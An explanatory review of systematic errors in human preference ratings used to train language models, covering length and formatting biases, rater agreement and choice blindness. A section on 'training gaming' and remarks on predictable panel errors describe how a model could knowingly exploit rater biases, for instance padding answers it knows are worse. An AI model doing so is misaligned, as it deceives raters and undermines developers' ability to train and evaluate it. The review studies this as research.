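# Systematic Errors in Human Preference Judgments of Language Model Outputs

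## How people rate model outputs and what counts as a systematic error

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first by predicting text and later from judgments of their own answers. Many of those judgments come from people, who pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers use these judgments to compare finished models and to train new ones. The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that score highly on a measure learned from human judgments.

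In a preference judgment, a person, called a rater, decides which of two or more outputs is better or scores a single output. Some of raters' mistakes are systematic, meaning that they repeatedly lean in the same direction, for instance towards answers that are long or sound confident. A model trained on these judgments can learn the same bias. Developers also collect judgments from other AI models, and outsiders do not know how much of the judging for the newest models comes from people and how much from AI.

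### One judgment from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why a spreadsheet formula returns an error, and the model writes two answers. Answer A gives the correct cause in three sentences, while Answer B fills a page with headings and numbered steps but gives the wrong cause. The rating steps described next are the usual ones.

Developers ask for a comparison because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The rater sees both answers on a screen and marks a choice, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers then discard most of that detail. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale but reduced each mark to a binary label before training, with one answer "chosen" and the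 other "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the one shown beside it, and both may be wrong.

Raters have little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave their raters three minutes for a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and ten minutes for a computer program. A rater can see in seconds that answer B looks thorough, but checking its diagnosis means opening a spreadsheet and trying it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, expect raters to take shortcuts and rely on fluency more than on facts, which take effort to check.

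Developers combine this label with many thousands of others to train a reward model, which predicts human judgments. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed to output a single score for each answer instead of predicting the next word. Training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. To update the language model itself, developers have it write answers to new prompts, which the reward model scores. Training then makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No person needs to read these answers. Thousands of judgments biased in the same direction can affect the result considerably, though a single judgment about a spreadsheet has almost no effect.

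### Annotators and users

Paid annotators and users both give these verdicts. Annotators usually work through a specialist vendor and follow a long document of instructions and corner cases. According to Lambert, these professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and a fairly small contract costs about $500,000. Users rate answers to their own requests, without pay and mostly without instructions, by pressing a thumbs-up button or choosing between two replies.

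Companies often use users' judgments only to compare models, but sometimes they also use them in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 ChatGPT update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

The two groups probably make different errors. The user with the broken spreadsheet knows what the sheet is for and can try the fix. But a user who asks for comments on their own essay has a stake in hearing that it is good, while an annotator reading a stranger's essay does not. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the answers, and lists this as an open question. Separating the roles might reduce the reward for flattery, but it would also make long conversations hard to collect, because the conversation has to continue while somebody else decides which reply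 was better.

### The standard, the rating and the learned score

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities. The intended standard is what the developers want ratings to measure, such as correctness. Careful experts without a time limit can estimate it, as can an automatic check in some cases, but experts are too expensive to use at scale. The human rating is the one a single person gives under ordinary conditions. The learned score is a cheap automatic substitute for the human rating, normally the output of a reward model, and training aims to increase it. In the spreadsheet case, A is better by the intended standard, but the human rating is higher for B. The learned score is probably higher for B too, because it imitates human ratings.

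In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average. The raters were students who, in a pilot, wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a stand-in that rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. The stand-in had a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between the full set of tests and the raters (0.49). A learned score can therefore be a poor measure of correctness because it copies human judgment well. When the researchers trained models with scores of this kind as the reward, human approval rose but correctness barely changed.

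If outputs get high learned scores but look bad to people, developers can see the problem by reading a few samples. Reading samples may not help when outputs score well because of raters' mistakes, since developers may make the same mistakes.

### From percentages to scores

To turn choices into scores, reward models mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater chooses A is

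P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[s(A) − s(B)])

Turned round, the gap in score equals the natural logarithm of the odds:

s(A) − s(B) = ln[ P / (1 − P) ]

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only gaps count: adding five points to every score would change nothing.

Suppose the two answers in each pair are equally good by the intended standard, but only one has some feature, such as a bulleted list. Without a bias, raters would split evenly and the score gap would be zero. If they choose the answer with the list 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, and a reward model that fits the data exactly will score that answer higher by ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

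An answer that would win 55% of comparisons on quality alone has an advantage of 0.20 over its rival. If the rival has the list and the two effects simply add, the better answer falls about 0.2 behind and wins only 45%. A bias of 0.41 is therefore enough to reverse the order of close pairs, though it would have little effect on a pair in which one answer is plainly bad.

Smaller leans in rater preference also count. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) calculate that a shift from 50% to 53% raises the log-odds by about 0.12. By the same formula, a shift from 90% to 93% raises them by 0.39, so the same three points have a larger effect where raters already nearly agree. Whether later training makes the favoured feature more common depends on further conditions, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

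### Random and systematic error

A systematic error is a departure from the intended standard that favours a recognisable kind of output. It does not average out over many ratings, unlike random errors such as misclicks or lapses of attention, which favour no particular kind of output.

Suppose again that two answers are equally good. If raters make only random errors, the split will typically be within about five points of 50% after 100 comparisons, and within half a point after 10,000. If raters instead choose the longer answer 60% of the time, the extra 9,900 comparisons only make the estimate of 60% more precise. A reward model trained on more data of this kind will reproduce the bias more accurately.

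Random error in training labels does surprisingly little harm to reward models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports the accuracy of reward models trained on randomly corrupted labels and tested on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels corrupted, close to the result with clean labels, and 76% with half corrupted. It fell to 53%, about chance, only when all the labels were random.

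A bias can persist after averaging even if it affects only some judgments. If a fifth of all judgments shift by 15 percentage points in the same direction, the overall preference shifts by three points, however many judgments the developers collect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this arithmetic to argue that annotators under strain, for instance after long exposure to distressing material, could tilt the data towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. There is no direct evidence for this hypothesis from preference data so far. They also make a more general and less speculative point that raters who share a bias will agree with one another, so checks that look for disagreement will not catch it.

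### An error relative to what?

A preference for long answers is an error only when it leads raters to choose a longer answer that the intended standard ranks equal to or below a shorter one. Raters are right to choose a longer answer to the spreadsheet question if it includes a step that the short one leaves out. Any claim of bias therefore needs a stated standard and a way to apply it.

Some formal accounts of RLHF do not include such a standard. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), for example, treats labels as samples from a population's preferences, which the reward model has to fit. If 60% of the population likes lists, a reward model that gives lists an extra 0.41 has fit those preferences correctly. This approach seems reasonable for tone or humour, but much less so for the cause of a spreadsheet error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that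 preference labels are not ground truth like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because people give them under instructions, time pressure and cultural context.

"Error" is also sometimes the wrong word for what raters do. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging recovers a true signal only if raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold reasonably stable views about it, and can express those views through the interface without distortion. Raters often don't share an understanding of "helpful". One may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own reading consistently. In that case neither has made a mistake, and the remedy is to rewrite the vague instructions.

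The strongest evidence of systematic error comes from tasks where nobody disputes the standard for a good output, such as factual questions and programs with tests. Where the standard is a matter of taste, a measured "bias" may show only that people like something the developers did not intend to reward.

### Three ways to find a bias

The cheapest method is regression on existing ratings. Researchers take a large set of judgments, measure features of each output, such as its length or number of lists, and estimate how well each feature predicts the rating when the others are held fixed. The ratings are real and plentiful, but the features correlate with quality, and a regression can't adjust for quality that nobody has measured. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive answers got higher overall scores, but could not tell from this whether assertiveness raised the scores or whether good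 answers come across as assertive. When raters measure the features, their overall impression of an answer can also bias the measurements. In the same study, crowdworkers marked more factual errors in an answer when the researchers showed it under the wrong prompt, although they had instructions to judge the facts in absolute terms.

An edited pair is two answers that differ mainly in one feature. Because the researchers created the difference, they know it came before the ratings, which avoids the doubt about cause and effect. However, changing one feature can also change others. Hosking and colleagues used a looser version of this design, giving models hidden instructions to write confidently or cautiously. The cautious instruction raised the share of answers that raters marked as refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers had to set refusals aside before comparing the rest. Raters also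 found answers in simpler language less assertive, so the design did not fully separate assertiveness from complexity of language.

Researchers can measure rater error directly by showing raters outputs already known to be right or wrong and counting their misjudgments. A common summary is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. This method works best on questions with an answer key, which are a small and unusual part of what people ask chatbots. For other questions, experts have to supply the correct answers, and experts make mistakes too. Hosking and colleagues labelled 300 outputs themselves for each type of error, and concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Counting misjudgments also doesn't show what caused them. The more convincing studies combine methods by deliberately changing one feature and then counting how many more errors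 raters miss.

### Training gaming

A model might come to exploit rater errors on purpose. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) says a model is training gaming when it understands its training process and aims to do well according to some part of the process that assigns reward. Such a model chooses outputs because they will score well in training, whatever its further aim. The idea follows Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), which called this "playing the training game". Carlsmith compares the model to an engineer who works for good performance reviews instead of good widgets. The engineer may value the reviews for their own sake or want the raise they lead to.

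An engineer who games performance reviews does much the same work as a conscientious one, as long as the reviews track the quality of the widgets. The two act differently when the reviews contain systematic errors, because those errors can be predicted and exploited. Similarly, a model that knew raters consistently favour long answers could write a long answer while knowing that another was right. It couldn't exploit random errors this way, since nobody can foresee which bad answer a distracted rater will let through. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, adds that training then favours the wrong motive, because a motive aimed at reward outscores the intended one wherever departing from the developers' intent earns more reward. The essay treats this as one influence among several, and notes that current models hardly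 behave in a way that maximises reward.

A model can exploit a rater without training gaming. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an early experiment in which a simulated claw was supposed to grasp a ball but fooled a human observer by hovering in front of the ball. Trial and error can find a trick like that without any understanding of observers. But it can reinforce only the tricks that a model happens to try, whereas a model that understood its raters could work out a new one and use it at the first opportunity.

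## How consistently people judge the same outputs

A model could gain more by exploiting raters if more of the variation in their ratings were predictable. Two raters may disagree about the same pair of answers because one was careless, because they want different things, or because either might have chosen differently on another day. If a model has no information about who will rate its answers, it can gain only from tendencies that most raters share.

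### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure is how often two raters choose the same answer from a pair, which would be 50% of the time if they chose at random. In OpenAI's early work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other about as often (73%). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), on a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports 73% agreement among the people who produced the training data and 77% in a separate group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, averaging about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic had not filtered workers by agreement and, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out, mostly let them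 interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

More recent agreement rates are only a little higher. In *RMB* (2024), a test for reward models, student annotators agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on a sample of 300 pairs. For comparison, if two raters each pick the stronger answer 84% of the time and err independently, they will agree on 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²).

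Other studies use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. If both answers win equally often, 73% agreement is a kappa of 0.46. On graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

Some recent datasets look close to unanimous by this weighted measure, but cleaning the data can raise the score substantially. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five labels per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded comparisons on which those three were far apart. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier dataset from the same company, NVIDIA, reports an initial kappa of 0.47 for helpfulness. Kappa rose to 0.71 after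 the researchers clarified the guidelines and removed outlying labels and untrusted annotators, and to 0.79 after they dropped another tenth of the samples. They left about half of all the annotations out of the dataset.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.39 for the HelpSteer2 annotations before this filtering, and 0.27 for MultiPref, a set of some 10,000 pairs with four raters each. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), crowdworkers scored 900 chatbot responses and reached 0.32 on a similar statistic that compares each person with the average of the others. The very high figures therefore describe the labels kept after filtering, and ordinary raters still disagree a good deal.

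### Agreement with one's own earlier verdict

Developers rarely ask the same person to judge the same outputs twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, they judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices and preferred the same answer in 51 of them, or 68%. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% for those where they had chosen "slightly better".

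The sample is small, so the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points either way, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", an option on the scale, rather than to the other answer.

A rater who picks their usual favourite of two outputs 80% of the time will repeat 68% of their choices (0.8² + 0.2²). Two raters with the same preferences and the same inconsistency would also agree with each other 68% of the time. Inconsistency alone could therefore produce about as much disagreement as most preference datasets contain, but a sample of ten people is too small to establish that it does. If it does, even the best possible predictor of raters' choices would be wrong about 20% of them.

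*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, reports an anecdote about one annotator who was asked to reproduce their own pairwise choices weeks later. They got 60% right, slightly below their 64% average when predicting other people's choices.

Some judgments are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. No repeated rating changed by more than one point, though that is a generous tolerance on a five-point scale. But agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was low, at 0.33 on a chance-corrected scale, so their standards probably differed.

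### Swapped choices that raters did not notice

In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked them to explain their choice. People missed 87% of the swaps, an effect known as choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used the same method with raters of AI answers.

Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's public preference data. On half of the trials, they then had to explain their choice on a new page that showed one answer with the words "You selected this response as the better one." On four of these trials per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected on only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

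The participants who did not report a swap may not all have been fooled, because a swap counted as noticed only if the participant wrote that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen. In 34.5% of the trials, the explanation fitted the original choice, which suggests some memory of it. In 21%, it fitted the swapped answer. One participant, for example, praised the "specific and accurate information" in an answer that called Lucifer a planet. Most of the other explanations were too vague to match either answer ("Good response. I like it"). Some participants who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

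Wu takes the result as evidence that people form preferences while being asked for them. It is weaker evidence about training labels, because the swap came after the participant had chosen, so the original label was already recorded and may have been sound. The page also showed no second answer for comparison, and people can forget which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they preferred and still be likely to choose the same one again. The experiment is more informative about written justifications. Developers who ask raters to explain their choices, as the HelpSteer3 team did, should not treat a fluent explanation as proof of a considered judgment.

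### Inconsistent annotators and harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, an existing dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. They found 44 cases where the same person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attribute 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real opinion and 14 to opinions they formed on the spot.

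They selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases cannot show how often people change their minds. The overall rate they give for PRISM, 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (19.9%), cannot show this either, because only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed, so different scores may have been justified.

Their study of consequences uses PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. No annotator scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each annotator's scores on prompts with the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They divided the variance of an annotator's scores within each theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that annotator's scores. A ratio near 1 means the scores within a theme are as scattered as a random selection, and a lower ratio counts as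 more consistent.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators, who decided by majority whether a prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. Discarding one of two equal halves moves the overall average by half the gap, or 6.6 points. According to the appendix, the labels changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Some close labels would probably change with any change of panel.

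The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Prompts on the same theme can differ in severity, and an annotator who scores them accordingly will have a higher ratio than one who gives them all 95. Someone who scores a whole theme near the top of the scale also has little room to vary, so the measure itself may partly produce the link between consistency and severity. The study provides fairly good evidence that strict and lenient annotators produce different labels, but weaker evidence that lenient annotators are inconsistent.

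Developers could not easily screen out the inconsistent annotators. The ratios varied continuously, with no separate group of bad raters, and age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues examined samples of pairs on which raters had clearly disagreed and recorded the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. The table gives the share of these pairs for which they recorded each cause.

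| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Disputes over refusals were also common in MultiPref, though rare in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal preference, not annotator error. The coding shows which differences between the answers raters probably reacted to. But nobody rated the pairs again, so it can't show whether the same people would make the same choices next time. For example, it can't distinguish a lasting preference for short answers from momentary impatience.

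Unclear instructions cause some of the disagreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked crowdworkers for a single verdict covering both helpfulness and safety, and they agreed 62% of the time. With a separate question for each, agreement rose to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety. Discussion can have a much larger effect. In OpenAI's work on summaries, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. This suggests many disagreements came from an overlooked detail or a different reading of the task, although colleagues also give way to one another in discussion.

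*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing inattention and vague guidelines, which cause some of the disagreement, but keeping disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience because it is informative.

### What averaging removes

Suppose developers show each pair to several raters and take the majority verdict. On ordinary pairs each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the better answer. On some pairs, however, the worse answer has a feature that raters tend to like, and the chance drops to 45%. If the raters judge independently, the majority chooses the better answer this often:

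| Raters per pair | Ordinary pairs | Worse answer has the favoured feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 3 | 78% | 43% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% |
| 11 | 92% | 37% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 16% |

Adding raters averages out individual lapses on ordinary pairs, but it makes the wrong verdict more certain on pairs that most raters misjudge. In this respect, a large panel is easier for a model to exploit than a single rater, because the panel's mistakes are more predictable.

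Averaging helps in practice, though less than this arithmetic suggests. In OpenAI's summary data, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labelers' errors were independent, agreement would have risen to 81%, assuming every pair was equally hard and the researchers were always right. Neither assumption holds, so the shortfall doesn't prove that the labelers shared a bias.

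The PluriHarms data include pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. Differences between annotators' scores for the two versions averaged out in one pair but not in another. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. For two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65, even though about 90 annotators scored both versions. The difference in averages is an error only if the two reactor requests are equally dangerous, which a single researcher judged them to be.

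Shared working conditions could also push raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that stress shifts raters towards emotionally validating answers, but the evidence so far comes from related jobs. Studies and press reports document sustained strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, some of whom may work for the same vendors as preference raters. The most direct test would check whether a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material. This would require individual work records that only companies and their vendors hold.

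Correlated errors also make a dataset less informative than one of the same size with independent errors. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, a standard survey formula divides the sample size by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, because no one has measured the real correlation for preference raters.

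## Preference for longer and more heavily formatted answers

People tend to score long, formatted answers higher. The preference for length is the easiest to measure of the tendencies that raters might share, and a model can satisfy it without knowing more about the subject. Headings, bullet points and bold type are just as easy to add. How much of this preference is error depends on whether the extra words add information, which ratings alone rarely show.

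### Ratings of answers to the same prompt

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt. The analysis covers 29,347 of these answers from 21 models, scored by 1,396 people living in 35 countries.

Simple averages would be misleading here. Some people score generously, some questions call for long answers, and some models write answers that are both longer and better. The regression therefore splits each score into parts:

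score = conversation + model + position + β₁ × length + β₂ × lists and headings + … + error

The conversation term is a separate constant for each conversation. It accounts for everything the competing answers share, including the prompt and how generously the person scores. The model term accounts for a model's average quality, and the position term for an answer's place on the screen. The remaining terms are twelve features that a program computed from the text, such as the logarithm of the word count. Each β is the difference in score associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in a feature (roughly, a typical difference between answers to the same prompt) when the other features are equal.

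| Feature | Points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points, which is modest given that the best and worst answers in a conversation were typically 52 points apart. The model and position terms alone explained 19.5% of the variation in scores within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to only 25.6%. Most of the variation therefore comes from chance or from factors not included in the regression.

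The answers were also short by current standards, with a median of 57 words, because the dataset dates from late 2023 and capped their length. People preferred somewhat fuller answers to very brief ones, but the results don't show whether they would prefer 2,000 words to 1,000.

After each conversation, participants rated the answer they had chosen on several qualities. They rated it as more factual and informative when it was longer than its rivals. This fits the evidence in the next section that longer explanations raise trust. The association with length was weak (0.09, where 1 is a perfect match), but the ratings had almost no association with a rough count of names and numbers per 100 words (0.01). Nobody checked the facts, so the longer answers may really have contained more of them. Participants may also have rated the answer highly on every quality because they had already chosen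 it.

People differed in how much they rewarded length. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for how widely each person spread their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. Some participants said they preferred shorter answers, and those who had asked for them in their other conversations gave length less weight.

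Personal information was of little practical use. A formula with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly, and adding the most useful personal information raised this by only 0.13 percentage points. The median of six conversations per person was too little data to estimate individual tastes. A model with an equally short history of its user would lose little by assuming average taste.

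### Votes on Chatbot Arena and in Indian languages

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted features of the winning and losing answers in 49,865 of these votes.

| | Winning answers | Losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 192 words | 160 words |
| Contain a list | 38.8% | 31.7% |
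| Contain bold type | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Contain an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% |
| Contain an emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Pairs in which both answers have a feature add equally to both columns, so the percentages give a minimum for how often an answer with the feature beat one without it. That minimum is 63% for bold type and 55% for lists. The true figures are probably higher, especially for lists, because a question that calls for a list will often get one from both models.

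These are raw counts, not adjusted for which models wrote the answers. If the better models of the time also wrote longer answers with more formatting, the table would look much the same even if users cared only about content. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also made pairs that differed only in formatting, but AI models judged those pairs, so those judgments are not evidence about people.

A preference for longer answers also appears in languages other than English. For *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had native speakers of ten Indian languages use their phones to compare answers from 30 models. The raters worked for Karya, a company that focuses on recruiting from rural and marginalised communities, and three of them judged each pair. The longer answer won slightly more often than the shorter one, and its advantage grew with the difference in length. GPT-4 judged the same pairs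 and chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer. The human raters favoured longer answers slightly more than GPT-4 did.

The advantage of longer answers shrank once the difference in length passed 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, because many of the models handled these languages badly. If so, people stopped rewarding length when the extra text was visibly poor. This study also compared strong models with weak ones without adjusting for the difference, so some of the apparent preference for length may reflect a preference for better models.

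### The same content with more words or more lists

Comparing edited versions of the same answer can separate the effect of length from the effect of content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer with more of one feature, such as length, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Raters compared the two rewritten versions, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

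Raters preferred the shorter answers, choosing the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear winner (33.7%). GPT-4o had been told to make the answers longer and change nothing else, so most of the added text was padding. Raters liked unnecessary jargon even less, choosing the version with more of it in 20.9% of pairs.

People favored lists, choosing the more structured version about as often as the study's reward models, which chose it in 89.5% of pairs. It is a little uncertain how much the two versions in each pair differed in structure, because the appendix prints the same instruction for producing the plain version as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o really received that instruction, some of the "plain" versions may have kept their lists.

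To test vagueness, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace detail on a few points with general remarks on many. The questions were about language research, so three of the researchers judged these pairs. They chose the vague version much less often than the reward models did (about 61%). This evidence is weaker than the other results because the judges knew what the study was testing.

The conditions may have made raters unusually alert to padding. Raters were told to pay close attention to content and formatting, and warned that work without a detailed justification would be rejected. Each judged at most three pairs per feature, whereas an annotator on the hundredth comparison of the day might well be more impressed by a long answer. Raters also agreed less about length than about lists. The published agreement scores imply that about one in six verdicts on length was unanimous, compared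 with about four in ten on lists.

The reward models chose the padded version in 60.1% of pairs, although people disliked it. An earlier paper, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), reported that rewarding length alone could reproduce most of the improvement from RLHF in its experiments. But AI judges stood in for people in measuring that improvement, so the result shows that longer answers easily satisfy automatic measures, but not whether human raters would accept them.

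### How strong the liking for lists is

A majority vote makes a preference look stronger than it is in any one rater. If three raters each independently choose an answer formatted as a list over a plain one 80% of the time, the majority will choose the list 90% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a score difference of 1.39, which would be enough for the list to beat a plain answer that would otherwise win three out of four comparisons.

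Ordinary ratings suggest a much smaller effect. In PRISM, an increase of one standard deviation in lists and headings was associated with a difference of less than two points out of 100. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train their reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list format, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, equivalent to a score difference of 0.64. When only one answer had jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, even though people clearly disliked added jargon in the edited pairs. This may be because technical vocabulary often comes with expert content in ordinary data.

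The difference probably arises because the two answers in an edited pair differ in almost nothing else. Even a mild liking for lists can then decide nearly every comparison, whereas in ordinary pairs raters also weigh differences in accuracy, relevance and tone. The 90% figure is good evidence that most people like lists, but weak evidence of how much bad content a list can make up for.

A list can make facts easier to find, so a preference for formatting is an error only when it leads raters to choose worse content. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 reversed its ranking of two answers after they added bold type or a numbered list to the lower-ranked one. They did not test this on people. A direct test would ask raters to choose between a good plain answer and a worse formatted one, and vary the difference in quality.

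Tastes in formatting also vary. *Diverging Preferences* found that formatting was a common cause of disagreement. The study covered only disputed pairs, so a large majority could still like lists, but its results suggest that a model that formats everything heavily would annoy some users.

### Whether length carries information

One defence of raters is that longer answers often say more, and the PRISM results partly support it. Length had a larger weight when the prompt was long, and it gained another 1.68 points in conversations about controversial topics. A sensible reader would want more text in these cases, since a detailed request has more parts to answer and a controversial topic has more sides to cover.

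The regression cannot separate this sensible preference from a bias because its model term captures only a model's average quality. If a model's answers are longer on topics where they are also better informed, the estimated effect of length will include some of the benefit of that knowledge.

Comparing two answers from the same model removes some of this problem. PRISM contains such pairs because, after the opening round, each participant continued with one model and rated two samples of its reply. Chen and colleagues used the weights from the opening round to predict which sample people would prefer, and were right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When they re-estimated the weights on these pairs, one standard deviation of length corresponded to 1.84 points, a third of its value in the opening round.

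The low success rate is for all the features together, so length alone would probably have done slightly worse. Some of the failures must be due to noise, as people often change their minds about similar answers. Even so, length and formatting are weak predictors of which of two replies from one model a person will prefer. Much of the effect in the opening round therefore seems to come from differences between models that correlate with length. The remaining 1.84 points could still reflect information, since the longer of two samples may contain an extra useful detail.

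The edited pairs test the effect of length more directly, and in them raters preferred the answer without the extra words by about two to one. Attentive raters seem to reward the qualities that usually come with length, and to mark an answer down when the added words contribute nothing. This limits what a model could gain by padding its answers. A model would be more likely to gain from adding material that looks informative, because raters who can't check the extra detail have to take it on trust. The edited pairs do not test this, since GPT-4o had instructions to add nothing of substance.

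### Studies that found almost no effect of length

Two studies found that preferred answers were hardly longer than rejected ones. In one of them, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) generated five answers to each instruction with a single small model, Alpaca-7B. They found no discernible difference in average length or number of distinct words between the answers people preferred and those they rejected.

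The design made any effect hard to detect. All the answers came from one model, and the researchers capped them at a length of 128, presumably in tokens, or about 100 words. People compared only 500 pairs and judged 31% of them "equal". The remaining 345 or so give a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a tendency as weak as the one between samples from the same model in PRISM could easily go unnoticed.

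People's preferences may also depend on how researchers ask for them. Bansal and colleagues collected scores for individual answers and choices between pairs of the same answers. When both methods produced a clear winner, it was the same answer in only about two-thirds of cases. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored them individually gave the denser answer a lower score because it was dense.

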